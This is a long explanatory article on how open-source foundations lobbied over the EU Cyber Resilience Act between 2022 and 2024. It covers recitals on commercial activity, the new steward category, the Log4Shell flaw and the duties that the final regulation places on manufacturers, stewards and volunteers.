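# Open-source foundations and EU technology law, from the Cyber Resilience Act to the AI Act

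## Open-source foundations and the way EU product law assigns duties

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and pass on its source code. Volunteers write much of it, often alongside employees of companies that use it. Open-source foundations are non-profit organisations that host many of the larger projects and give them legal, financial and technical support.

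Between 2022 and 2026 these foundations and their allies lobbied the European Union over two laws. The Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for artificial-intelligence systems and the large models they are built on, some of which anyone can download. Both disputes were about who is responsible for the safety of something that anyone may copy, alter and reuse. Legislators based the structure of both laws on EU rules for physical goods such as toys and machines, which make one company, the manufacturer, responsible for each product, but open-source projects seldom have anyone in that position.

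### Making and reusing open-source software

A project usually begins with one person or a small group who publish code on a hosting site such as GitHub. Anyone may propose a change. The maintainers, who have authority over the official version, review each proposal and accept or reject it. When they think a version is ready, they publish it as a package in a repository, an online collection of ready-to-install components such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python or Maven Central for Java. A developer elsewhere names the package in a list of dependencies, and a program called a package manager fetches it along with every other package it needs to run. A company can therefore ship code from hundreds of projects whose maintainers it has never contacted. Programmers call the makers of a component "upstream" and those who build on it or use it "downstream".

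*Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (Black Duck, 2026) reports that 98 percent of the 947 commercial codebases the firm examined between November 2024 and October 2025 contained open source. The average application had 1,180 open-source components, up from 911 a year earlier. The sample is drawn from Black Duck's own code-audit clients, many of them companies in the middle of a merger or acquisition. The 98 percent includes any codebase with at least one open-source component, so it does not measure how much of the code is open source. About one component in six was missing from the package managers' lists because developers had pasted it in or copied it from a supplier, so a company that checked only those lists would not know it was there.

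Because the code is free, a company that depends on it has little reason to pay for its upkeep. Ruohonen, Choudhary and Alami (2024), in *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software*, connect this with the "tragedy of the commons", the idea that people neglect what everyone shares, though they note that scholars contest the concept. They studied grants from two bodies that try to make up for the missing funding, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency and the Open Source Security Foundation. In late November 2024 the two bodies' websites listed 44 and 24 funded cases respectively, a small number compared with the 1,180 components in an average application.

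### Foundations and other open-source organisations

Open-source foundations exist largely to do things that a loose group of programmers cannot easily do, such as hold a bank account, own a trademark or sign a contract for servers. The Apache Software Foundation, a US non-profit founded in 1999, gives its projects a common legal home, shared infrastructure and a common release procedure, while a committee of volunteers runs each project. The Eclipse Foundation is based in Brussels. Gaël Blondelle, its chief membership officer, said in Electronic Specifier's interview *Eclipse Foundation bridges open source and regulation* that it hosts more than 400 projects. One of them, ThreadX, is an operating system that runs on over 12 billion small devices.

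The Linux Foundation, the largest of the group, is a trade association under US law, with companies as paying members. It supports the Linux kernel and hundreds of other projects, and it opened a European arm in 2022. The much smaller Python Software Foundation holds the rights to the Python programming language and runs the package index PyPI, so it distributes a great deal of code that it neither wrote nor chose.

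Foundations have limited power over the development of the projects they host. They can require a project to follow rules on licences, voting and security reports as a condition of hosting, but they do not employ most of the people who write the code and cannot order a volunteer to fix a flaw by a set deadline.

The Open Source Initiative, a US non-profit founded in 1998, maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria, and approves licences that meet them. OpenForum Europe is a Brussels policy think tank, and neither organisation hosts software projects. Both signed the Eclipse Foundation's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), as did Linux Foundation Europe and several business associations, among them France's CNLL, whose members sell open-source products and services. The two kinds of organisation also overlap, as Blondelle was on the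 Open Source Initiative's board at the time of his interview.

### The no-warranty clause

Nearly every open-source licence disclaims responsibility. Under the MIT licence, one of the shortest and most popular, users receive the software "as is", without warranty of any kind, and the authors accept no liability for damage. Authors have good reason to insist on this, because they are not paid and cannot insure themselves against uses they will never hear of.

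The clause applies only between the author and the person who takes the code under the licence. It cannot override mandatory law, the rules that apply whatever the parties have agreed. EU product-liability law, for instance, gives injured people claims that no contract term can remove. A licence has even less effect on product-safety duties, because a manufacturer owes them to the public, and they are enforced by state authorities that are not parties to the licence. Licence drafters recognised this limit, so the disclaimer in the Apache License 2.0 applies "unless required by applicable law", and version 3 of the GNU General Public License has a similar reservation.

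For most maintainers, the limit had little practical effect until 2022. EU law did not directly impose security requirements on digital products in general. Legislators cited this gap in the preamble to the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) as a reason for passing the law.

### The EU product-law model

A company that sells a connected baby monitor in the EU under its own name is the manufacturer, even if a contractor designed or built the device. The European Commission publishes instructions for companies in this position, which come down to four steps:

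1. The manufacturer works out which EU laws cover the product and which harmonised standards exist for it. These are European technical standards, and a manufacturer that follows them gains a legal presumption of compliance.
2. It tests the product against the requirements of those laws, a procedure with the name "conformity assessment". Where the risk is higher, a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities have appointed, must take part.
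3. It compiles technical documentation and signs an EU declaration of conformity, by which it takes sole responsibility for the product.
4. It affixes the CE mark and may then sell the product throughout the European Economic Area.

According to the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance, the manufacturer remains responsible even if it subcontracts the work. Importers must verify that a manufacturer outside the EU has taken the required steps, and distributors must check for the CE marking and the documents.

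These duties begin when the manufacturer places the product on the market, that is, when it first supplies the product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The Cyber Resilience Act's definition of market supply covers products that a business gives away, so free software can fall under the law if the supply is commercial. Much of the lobbying was about the term "commercial activity".

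National market surveillance authorities check goods already on sale. They can demand documentation, order a correction or have a product withdrawn, but this enforcement depends on being able to identify someone responsible. According to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026), authorities checked nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces for details such as the name and contact address of a responsible person in the EU. They found that 42 percent of the listings lacked required information.

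The system is due for revision. *Towards the EU Product Act* (2026) sets out the demands of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, for a coming European Product Act. In September, the Commission was drafting a law on non-compliant imports, with centralised enforcement and a market surveillance fee, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026). Both mainly concern goods from online marketplaces.

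The AI Act follows the same design, with a "provider" in the manufacturer's role. AI systems that the act classes as high-risk must carry the CE mark.

### Where the model fits poorly

The maintainer of a small library that converts date formats might sell nothing, so there is no first sale to mark when the library is placed on the market and no revenue to pay for an assessment. The code might have been public since its first draft, and a new version may come out every week.

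The maintainer also has no contract with the companies that use the library, and usually does not know who they are. Traditional product law assumes such relationships exist. According to the guidance that Certifico reprints, importers should hold a written assurance that they can obtain the manufacturer's documentation and should always be able to contact the manufacturer.

Reuse raises a further difficulty, because manufacturers assess a product for the uses they intend or can reasonably foresee, and a date library might end up in a game or in a hospital pump. The maintainer cannot prohibit its use in the pump, since the Open Source Definition bars licence terms that exclude a field of use. Under EU guidance, as the law firm CMS explains, anyone who substantially modifies a product takes on the duties of an original manufacturer. That rule is sensible for somebody who rebuilds industrial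 machines, but it causes trouble in open source, where people ordinarily work by changing a product and passing it on.

The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the standard handbook on this body of law, has a chapter on the actors in the supply chain. Its headings include manufacturers, importers, distributors, fulfilment services, online intermediaries and end-users, but none is for someone who publishes a component free of charge and has no further dealings with its users.

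The handbook does cover the manufacturer of the final product, which must foresee the risks of the software inside it, as the law firm Cooley (2022) noted. That company has customers and revenue, and it chose the component, so there is a strong case for leaving every duty with it, as open-source groups argued. But a company that repairs its own copy protects only its own customers, whereas a repair in the original project reaches everyone who updates. In the final Cyber Resilience Act, legislators gave most duties to manufacturers and a few light ones to "open-source software stewards", a new category that includes certain foundations.

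### Log4Shell

In December 2021 a flaw in Log4j showed how far a problem in one free component could spread. Log4j is code that other programs use to record what they are doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, and developers have put it into thousands of other software packages. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) traces the flaw to July 2013, when the project team accepted a feature contributed by a community member. The feature let Log4j look up data on other servers while writing a log entry. An attacker who could get the right text into a log, for instance by typing it into a form, could therefore make the machine fetch and run the attacker's code.

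An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. The volunteers had a fix in the source code by 5 December but had not yet released it when a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on WeChat on 9 December. Apache brought the release forward to the next day. US government analysts gave the flaw, known as Log4Shell, the maximum severity score of 10.0. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it. Researchers meanwhile found more flaws in Log4j, so administrators who had just upgraded had to upgrade again.

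The maker of a baby monitor can write to its retailers about a flaw, but Apache had no list of customers to warn about the vulnerability in Log4j. Many organisations did not know which of their systems contained Log4j, often because it was inside a product they had bought. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from the vulnerability.

The Cyber Safety Review Board credited Apache with clear procedures for vetting code and a prompt response, and did not blame the foundation. It found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, though it warned that nobody collects reliable figures. It criticised the conditions in which volunteers work, without the money for expert audits of their code, and also found that few organisations could respond at the speed required. These are separate failings, and a legal duty on product makers to know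 and update their components would have helped with the search in December 2021 but would not by itself have funded a review of the 2013 contribution.

EU legislators described the same problems in general terms in the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act: widespread vulnerabilities, inconsistent security updates, and users who lack the information to choose secure products.

### How an EU law comes about

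Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal, usually after a public consultation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, must both agree to the text. In Parliament, a committee takes charge, and one of its members, the rapporteur, drafts amendments before Parliament settles its position. In the Council, national officials work through the text line by line until ministers can adopt a common position. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then merge the two versions in closed meetings called trilogues, with the Commission present, and both bodies vote on the result.

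Lobbyists need a different approach at each stage. They can answer the Commission's consultation, offer amendments to members of Parliament, or talk to national ministries. During trilogues they depend on contacts and leaked drafts. In April 2023, seven months after the Commission published its proposal, the Eclipse Foundation and its co-signatories sent their open letter to Parliament and the Council, complaining that their community had no established relationship with either institution.

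The legal force of a concession also depends on where it appears in the text. An EU regulation has numbered articles, which are binding, preceded by numbered recitals, which give the reasons for them. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify a departure from the articles, although judges and authorities consult recitals when an article is unclear. The articles of the Cyber Resilience Act cover free supply if it takes place in the course of a commercial activity. The sentence that treats open-source software as non-commercial, as long as its manufacturer does not monetise it, is in recital 18.

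## The dispute over the Cyber Resilience Act proposal, September 2022 to December 2023

When Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced new cybersecurity rules in 2021, she spoke of connected devices, but the Cyber Resilience Act proposal that the Commission published on 15 September 2022 covered almost all software on the EU market, whether or not it was part of a device. Mike Milinkovich, the Eclipse Foundation's executive director, said in heise's interview *Open Source* (2023) that the change surprised open-source groups and the wider industry. In his view, there would have been no dispute if the proposal had covered only devices.

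### Recital 10 and its signs of commercial activity

The Commission did exempt some open source. Under recital 10 of the European Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), the regulation would not apply to open-source programs "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". The recital went on to give four possible signs of commercial activity:

- charging a price for the product
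- charging a price for technical support
- providing a software platform through which the manufacturer earns money from other services
- using personal data for any purpose except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability

Few disputed that charging for software was a commercial activity, but under the proposal, paid support, providing a platform or using personal data could also bring people who give their software away under the law. NLnet Labs, a Dutch charity, writes free programs for routing internet traffic and for the domain name system, which translates internet names into addresses. Network operators pay the charity for support because they want the programs to remain available. Maarten Aertsen, who works there, concluded that this income made the charity's work a commercial activity and that the law would therefore cover its free software.

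A single maintainer might have the same problem. At FOSDEM, the yearly gathering of open-source developers in Brussels, a Red Hat engineer described a maintainer who helps a stranger get a program running and then receives money from them through a sponsorship page. The engineer regarded the payment as a donation but feared that authorities could treat it as a fee for technical support, according to *Cyber resilience* (2023), a transcript of the session.

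The platform and personal-data signs could also have applied to foundations. A foundation that gave away a program and earned money from an add-on shop inside it would have had reason to worry about the platform sign. A project that collected identifiable usage data to decide which features to build would have been using personal data for a purpose outside the three the Commission allowed.

The proposal did not define commercial activity. A representative of DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, told the FOSDEM audience that the word "commercial" occurred only twice in 85 pages. Aertsen's *Open-source software vs. the proposed Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) cites the Commission's Blue Guide, under which non-profit organisations can carry out commercial activities, authorities must judge case by case, and occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally do not count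 as commercial. The exception for occasional supplies was of little help to projects that many people rely on, because they publish new versions regularly. BIND, a widely used domain-name server, had been shipping for about 40 years.

### The duties that developers feared

Developers of a project that counted as commercial would have had all the duties of a manufacturer, from assessing risks to affixing the CE mark, and would have had to handle vulnerabilities for five years. According to GitHub's *No cyber resilience without open source sustainability* (2023), the fines could reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide revenue.

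Aertsen worried most about conformity assessment. Manufacturers could assess ordinary products themselves, but the proposal set stricter procedures for two classes of "critical" products listed in an annex. Benjamin Bögel, the Commission official who presented the proposal at FOSDEM, said critical products made up roughly a tenth of those covered and gave firewalls, processors and operating systems as examples. For these, an independent auditor would have to examine either the product or the developer's quality system. Developers of products in the lower class could avoid the audit by following a harmonised standard, where a suitable one existed.

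Aertsen found open-source programs in almost every software category in the annex, including OpenSSH, which administrators use to control remote computers, and the operating system FreeBSD. He expected almost all of NLnet Labs' programs to count as critical. The Internet Society had given a similar warning about external assessment in October, in *The EU’s Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem* (2022).

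An audit suits a company with written procedures and managers who can answer questions about them. NLnet Labs had 15 staff, 14 of them engineers or developers, and no compliance department. The Commission had told auditors to reduce their fees for small and medium-sized enterprises, but many open-source projects are loose groups with no legal form. Income was also scarce. Aertsen estimated that two of the charity's routing programs had 2,000 installations and 1,400 user networks respectively, and that fewer than ten of these users paid towards development. The standards route was uncertain because the European standards bodies had not yet written the standards, and few open-source developers took part in their work. Even so, he expected NLnet Labs to work towards the CE mark, though this would leave less time for programming.

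He also objected to the rule against supplying products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. As he read it, developers would have to fix every known flaw, however minor, leaving less time to defend against undiscovered ones. Bögel replied that Parliament and the Council were already discussing the point. Another worry was that a "substantial modification" would require a new assessment. NLnet Labs publishes many releases, and nobody could tell him whether a small corrective one would count.

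The rules on unfinished software also did not fit how open-source projects work. The proposal let developers release test versions only for a limited time. The Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), a non-profit that develops BIND, keeps about 30 years of old versions online, which engineers use to find when a fault first appeared. Aertsen feared that ISC would have to take this archive down. In its comments on *The Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), ISC also warned that a narrow exemption would discourage volunteers from turning professional and push developers away from the non-profit model. Both organisations were also concerned about the diversity of domain-name programs, because a flaw in one program leaves others working if they share no code with it.

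In its submission to the Commission, *What is the Cyber Resilience Act and why it’s dangerous for Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative focused on the CE mark, asking that responsibility for it never rest with anyone who does not directly profit from deploying the software. It also quoted the Eclipse Foundation, which had more staff and money than most but feared that the obligations would "cripple" both the foundation and its community. The Python Software Foundation warned in April 2023 that it could face liability for products that contained Python code but had earned it nothing.

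Aertsen did not treat these readings as certain and repeatedly asked officials to show him that he was wrong. Bögel told the FOSDEM audience that the law would probably not affect most of them. But when an audience member asked whether it would cover a charity like NLnet Labs, Bögel said that he could not give a straight answer and that it depended on the individual case, which gave little guidance to a small organisation deciding whether to accept a support contract.

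### The Commission's reasons

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)454* (2022) estimated the annual global cost of cybercrime at €5.5 trillion by 2021 and attributed it partly to insecure products and irregular updates. At FOSDEM, Bögel said that the EU had relied on voluntary measures for 20 years without success. He argued that companies rushing to be first to market have little reason to spend time on security.

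He had four reasons for leaving out non-commercial open source: EU product law traditionally covers only commercial activity, it would be unfair to regulate people who earn nothing from a product, those people might stop developing it, and small companies depend on free components.

However, Bögel rejected an exemption for all open source, because makers of proprietary software could then escape the law by switching to an open licence. He also pointed out that companies make money in many ways besides charging a price, such as placing advertisements in an app or selling expensive support. He said that, in fairness, the law should cover anyone "truly making money" with a project.

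An audience member asked why the Commission used the word "commercial" when it suited open source so badly. Bögel answered that the concept was common to all EU product law and that the companies the Commission had consulted wanted to keep a framework they already knew. The Open Source Initiative had suggested "deployment for trade" instead. It argued that the cost of maintaining a program has little to do with the profit others make by deploying it, and that a longer list of commercial activities would not solve this problem.

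Another participant asked how the law would prevent a repeat of the flaw in Log4j, a free logging component, which had forced organisations around the world into emergency repairs. The law would not apply to the volunteers who maintain Log4j without charge. Bögel replied that manufacturers would have to check the components they use. For a low-risk product, it might be enough to check whether the component received regular security updates, but a maker of critical equipment would have to look much more closely. The participant also suggested public funding for critical open-source projects, which the proposal did not provide.

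The argument about switching licences is persuasive, and even open-source groups accepted it. The Open Source Initiative said in *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act* (2023) that excluding all open-source software would create a loophole for "openwashing", the practice of presenting a product as more open than it is. The head of policy at Open-Xchange, a German open-source company with about 270 staff, opposed a full exemption because proprietary competitors would then claim that open source was a toy. He still thought the law was badly designed for software, because the same developer can be manufacturer, distributor, importer and user at once.

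However, the loophole argument does not explain why the law should cover a charity that gives everything away and sells support to pay its engineers. Bögel came close to acknowledging this at the end of the session, when he said that a project that only recovered its costs might be "something else". By then the two sides largely agreed in principle but still disagreed about how to separate covering costs from making a profit.

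### Proposed wording and open letters

Campaigners began with detailed comments on the text. In January 2023 OpenForum Europe sent the Commission a submission on recital 10, with the support of the Eclipse Foundation, the Open Source Initiative and three business associations. The Open Source Initiative wanted the exemption moved into an article and "should" changed to "shall", because developers could not rely confidently on a recital.

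GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, proposed replacement text in its *Position Paper Cyber Resilience Act* (2023). It kept the platform and personal-data signs of commercial activity but replaced "technical support services" with subscriptions to software updates. It added that technical support, consulting and financial sponsorship were not products within the regulation's scope. GitHub too wanted the exemption in an article, Article 2. Under this wording, NLnet Labs could have sold support without losing the exemption as long as its updates remained free.

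The open letter of 17 April 2023 dealt with consultation rather than wording. The page on which the Eclipse Foundation published it has thirteen lines of signatories, but the Finnish Centre for Open Systems and Solutions appears twice under different forms of its name. Twelve organisations therefore signed, the number that the Eclipse Foundation gave in its press release:

- foundations and other non-profit bodies: the Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe, The Document Foundation, the Software Heritage Foundation, OW2, the Open Source Initiative and OpenForum Europe
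- business associations and competence centres: APELL for Europe as a whole, CNLL in France, ESOP in Portugal, the Open Source Business Alliance in Germany and the Finnish centre

The signatories complained that the open-source community had been "underrepresented" while the act was being developed. They wrote that open source made up more than 70 percent of the software in digital products in Europe, and that the EU was about to regulate it without consulting the community in depth. They asked legislators to recognise the particular character of open-source software, consult the community during the negotiations, take account of its varied ways of working, and set up a permanent channel for dialogue. They also offered to send a delegation immediately.

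Milinkovich told heise in October that no official delegation had ever met the Commission, though there had been many formal and informal conversations. He thought officials were listening to the foundations but was less sure that they understood them. He partly blamed the foundations, saying they should have explained their work to policymakers years earlier.

It is disputed whether the Commission did enough to involve the open-source community. Bögel said that anyone could have answered the three-month public consultation before the proposal, but he admitted that large companies have more resources to follow such consultations. Stefane Fermigier (2024), writing from the perspective of open-source businesses in *Lost in Legislation*, said that the officials in charge had stayed away from a workshop on open source in late 2022 and had refused repeated requests for meetings. He also wrote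 that the Commission's own open source office had no part in drafting the law. At FOSDEM in 2023, a Commission official had said that every proposal passes through all the relevant departments before publication. This can be consistent with Fermigier's claim about the office if it saw the text only late or if its comments had little weight.

On 25 July the organisations behind Joomla, WordPress, TYPO3 and Drupal, free programs for running websites, wrote to EU legislators. In TYPO3's *Open Letter on the Significance of Free and Open Source Software* (2023), they estimated that their programs powered more than half of all European websites. They asked that technical support never count as a commercial activity and criticised the limits on unfinished software, since thousands of outside users test their early versions before a final release. They also described a case that recital 10 left unclear,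 in which a non-profit association is a program's official vendor and helps pay for it but sells nothing, and volunteers write all the code.

In September the Eclipse Foundation (2023) reported that it had signed another letter with leading European open-source organisations. The signatories warned that the act could leave small companies with fewer open-source projects to use and give large corporations more control over those that remained. In *Europe's Open Source Industry's Statement on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), issued on 14 September, the business association APELL supported the law's aims and accepted that for-profit software suppliers have a responsibility for security.

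### The Council and Parliament texts of July 2023

National officials in the Council began working on the proposal in autumn 2022. According to the Council of the EU, the Swedish presidency held eleven meetings and produced four compromise texts in the first half of 2023, and Spain circulated a further revision on 3 July. Ministers' representatives agreed on a negotiating position on 19 July.

The Council's text, quoted in ISC2's *But does the revised Computer Resiliency Act text calm open-source fears* (2023), said the regulation should apply only to open-source software supplied in the course of a commercial activity. This sentence changed little on its own, because the Commission's recital had already excluded everything supplied outside such an activity. The difference was in the surrounding explanations. Bert Hubert, a Dutch software developer who wrote several analyses of the act, noted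 that the Council named some typical open-source practices that need not be commercial in themselves. He still found the text ambiguous, because it left each case to a "product by product" judgement and nobody could point him to a clear EU definition. Milinkovich was more satisfied, telling heise that open source would be "mostly okay" under the Council version.

Parliament's industry committee was in charge of the proposal, with the Italian liberal Nicola Danti as rapporteur. Agence Europe's *Cyber Resilience Act, ‘Danti’ report seeks to avoid placing too much responsibility* covered the committee's first debate in April. Bertuzzi described in Euractiv a third complete revision that Danti's office circulated on 22 June. The committee approved its text by 61 votes to 1 with 10 abstentions on 19 July, the same day the Council approved its own.

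GitHub published the draft's open-source passages shortly before the vote. A new paragraph in Article 2 would have applied the regulation to open source only when it was supplied commercially. This would have put the limit in a binding article, as the Open Source Initiative and GitHub had wanted. The committee also protected individual contributors and stated that hosting code on an open repository does not in itself put a product on the market. Package indexes and sites such as GitHub would therefore mostly have avoided the regulation's obligations.

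The recitals on how to recognise commercial activity caused the trouble, because the committee wanted authorities to look at how a project developed its software as well as how it supplied it. Full decentralisation, with no single company controlling what went into the code, would indicate that a project was non-commercial. A project would generally be commercial if its main contributors were company employees and they or their employers could control which changes it accepted. Donations to a project that sought no profit would not count as a sign of commercial activity unless they came from companies and recurred.

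Suppose that engineers at two car-parts makers write most of a free communications library at the Eclipse Foundation and decide together which changes to accept, while each employer gives a yearly sum towards testing. The foundation sells nothing, but under the committee's recitals, the engineers' control and the recurring company donations would both be signs that the project was commercial. The Commission's 2022 recital mentioned neither, so on this point Parliament's draft was stricter than the Commission's proposal.

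The committee seems to have been thinking instead of a company that publishes its product under an open licence, keeps control of the code and earns money from related business. The draft refers to a "single organisation" generating revenue in this way. But companies also pay people to work on shared projects, and the test did not distinguish well between the two situations.

GitHub objected that companies might forbid their staff to contribute and that projects might turn away maintainers with corporate employers. It overstated the rule when it wrote that any project in which a company employee had the right to change the code would have to comply. The draft concerned the main contributors and said only that such projects should "generally" count as commercial. The criticism of the donation rule was stronger, because many maintainers are overworked and regular payments from the companies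 that use their code are among the few practical ways to give them time.

GitHub also objected to the vulnerability reporting rules. Manufacturers would have to warn ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning that attackers were exploiting a flaw, even if no patch existed. Security specialists usually share such information only with people who can help fix the problem. The committee had tried to reduce the danger by requiring ENISA to share details of unpatched flaws only with those who needed to know, and by exempting small and medium-sized manufacturers from the first warning. GitHub remained unconvinced. It urged readers to contact their members of Parliament and said the Council's text better reflected how developers build open source.

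DevClass reported that the Apache Software Foundation called the act an "impending tragedy". In October, while negotiations were under way, Milinkovich still considered both the committee's text and the Commission's original seriously harmful. He predicted that many suppliers would find it easier to forbid the use of their code in Europe than to comply.

### The appearance of the steward

The final law calls bodies such as the Eclipse Foundation open-source software stewards. This category was not in the Commission's 2022 recital on open source or in the committee passages that GitHub published in July 2023. It appeared in drafts from the later negotiations, which Bert Hubert described in *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem* (2023) before the final deal.

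In the version Hubert saw, a steward had to supply open-source products on the market to keep them viable. It also had to provide infrastructure for them, for example by hosting code or holding trademarks, or govern and manage them. Developers had to produce the software collaboratively, which the draft defined as no single person controlling development. Hubert found this contradictory, since a steward was supposed to govern software that nobody was allowed to control. By his reading, a program he wrote alone would not count as collaborative, but it would if he gave a friend the right to change the code.

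Stewards would have had to document vulnerabilities and fix them without delay, test and review security, distribute patches safely and have a policy for receiving reports of flaws. They would have had to cooperate with market surveillance authorities and notify ENISA of security incidents within 24 hours. They would have faced no financial penalties, but Hubert thought a steward's life could still become "quite miserable".

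He preferred to leave foundations out and strengthen manufacturers' duty to check their components. Companies could then meet that duty by joining coalitions to pay for audits and improvements of the open-source projects they all used. He reasoned that electronics companies already have compliance staff and revenue, while it is hard to say when an informal project has become organised enough to regulate. He liked some elements already in the drafts, such as voluntary security attestations and a duty on manufacturers to send their fixes back to the original developers. His proposal would have done less for software that no manufacturer includes in a product, such as the email program Thunderbird, but he thought such cases were rare.

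Hubert did not say who had proposed the steward category, and neither did the Open Source Initiative or OpenForum Europe in their comments on the deal. The negotiators met behind closed doors, so the answer would have to come from their working papers. The open letter of April 2023, the Open Source Initiative's submission and the letter from the four website projects contain no request for a new category with its own duties.

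The foundations did, however, make an argument that fits the idea. The April signatories offered their expertise on how professional organisations could support the law. In October, Milinkovich said that thousands of companies use the same Eclipse projects and that it made no sense for each to repeat the same compliance work. He wanted companies to do as much of it as possible together, in the original project, and he thought that foundations with common policies were better placed to organise this than a lone project on GitHub. This offer of help does not establish that foundations asked for legal duties, but it does suggest why negotiators might have considered them suitable for some.

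### The agreement of 30 November 2023

ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act* dates the deal between Parliament and the Council to 30 November 2023. Four days later, OpenForum Europe's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Takes a Leap Forward* (2023) quoted the two clarifications that mattered most to the organisation. Supplying open-source products "not monetised by their manufacturers" would not be a commercial activity, and authorities should ignore the circumstances in which a product was developed and how its development was financed.

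The rule on development and financing removed the most disputed parts of the committee's draft. In the Eclipse example, it would no longer matter who employed the engineers or that their employers paid for testing every year, only whether anyone was earning money from supplying the library itself.

The dispute over paid support ended in a compromise. *Free and Open in the Latest Draft of the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) reproduces the text of 20 December, in which charging for support is a sign of commercial activity only if the price exceeds actual costs. The committee's July draft already had this condition, and Bögel had hinted at it in February. NLnet Labs could therefore continue to fund its engineers through support contracts, as long as it made no profit on them. GitHub and the website projects had asked that support not count at all.

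Most foundations welcomed the result. Milinkovich wrote in the Eclipse Foundation's *Good News on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023) that the final revisions appeared largely to exclude the open-source community. The Apache Software Foundation called the outcome much better than most people could have imagined at the end of the summer. Aertsen added a note to his 2022 article saying that legislators had heard his concerns and were dealing with them. He later reported in *What I learned in Brussels* (2024) that developers of open-source products could now always assess their own work if they published the technical documentation, which was close to what he had asked for at FOSDEM.

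The Open Source Initiative said in *The European regulators listened to the Open Source communities!* (2024) that legislators had accepted its recommendation from a year earlier. They did accept its request to keep responsibility for the CE mark away from people who do not profit. But they kept the word "commercial", which it had asked them to replace, and put the sentence about monetisation in a recital, although it had asked for the exemption to be in an article.

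### Remaining disagreements among open-source groups

Keeping duties away from foundations left those duties with the companies that sell open source, many of them small. A small company that adapts a free program and sells it to local councils faced new costs, even if the foundations could describe the deal as a success. APELL had accepted in September that its members should be responsible for the products they sell, but this did not mean they were content with the law. Even OpenForum Europe, in its message of welcome, warned that the act remained a regulatory challenge for businesses that earn money from software. Fermigier called the legislative process a "debacle".

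Debian, a volunteer project that publishes a free operating system, was concerned about even smaller sellers. The Open Source Initiative called them "digital artisans", people who use open-source software commercially on a small scale. An example is a technician who sells second-hand computers with Debian installed. Since volunteers would not have to put a CE mark on the system, the technician would need to know whether he had to. Experts had told the Open Source Initiative that using such a system commercially was unlikely to require a CE mark for the system itself, but it still wanted the Commission to confirm this in official guidance.

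The steward category suited Debian less well than Eclipse. Two legal bodies, one in France and one in the United States, manage Debian's money but have no say over its code. When someone at FOSDEM's *CRA PLD panel* (2024) asked whether these bodies would be stewards, Bögel declined to give legal advice on a single project. He said that hosting the platform where developers collaborate, making decisions about a project or steering its development would each suggest that a body is a steward.

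## What the 2024 Cyber Resilience Act requires of volunteers, stewards and manufacturers

The European Parliament and the Council signed the Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, on 23 October 2024. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, except products such as medical devices and cars, which have their own rules. Manufacturers have the full set of duties, stewards have only a few, and volunteers who earn nothing from their code have none.

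A person's or organisation's role under the Act depends on whether the software is free and open-source, whether someone supplies it commercially, and whether an organisation supports it in the way Article 3(14) describes. These questions apply to each program separately, so a foundation or company can have different roles for different programs.

### Is the software free and open-source?

Under Article 3(48), software counts as free and open-source only if its source code is openly shared and its licence gives everyone the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute it. An open licence alone is not enough. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) explains in its playbook for stewards that a program does not qualify if only paying customers can get the source code.

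Software that does not meet the Act's definition of open source may still be outside the law if nobody supplies it commercially. But it cannot have a steward, and its maker cannot rely on the special rules for open source in recital 18. The maker also loses the easier route to self-assessment that Aertsen reported. Article 32(5) allows this route for the "important" product categories, which include many security and network programs, but not for the separately listed "critical" products.

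### Does anyone supply it commercially?

The act applies to products that someone supplies "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. Recital 15 gives these possible signs of such an activity:

- charging a price for the product
- charging for technical support, unless the price only covers actual costs
- intending to monetise the product, for instance by providing a platform through which the manufacturer earns money from other services
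- making users agree to the processing of their personal data, for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability
- accepting donations that exceed the costs of designing, developing and providing the product

Processing personal data now counts as a sign of commercial activity only when it is a condition of use, a narrower test than in the Commission's proposal. A project that lets users switch off its usage statistics is therefore unlikely to count as commercial on this ground. The proposal's list of signs did not include donations. Under the recital, accepting them without intending to make a profit is not commercial. This helps maintainers with sponsorship pages, although the recital leaves unclear whether volunteers may count their unpaid time as a cost.

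Under recital 18, supplying open-source software without monetising it is not commercial, and authorities should ignore how developers paid for the work. Both rules come from the 2023 agreement. The recital adds that a component meant for other companies' products falls under the act only if its original manufacturer monetises it. Regular releases do not in themselves make a project commercial, which helps projects such as BIND.

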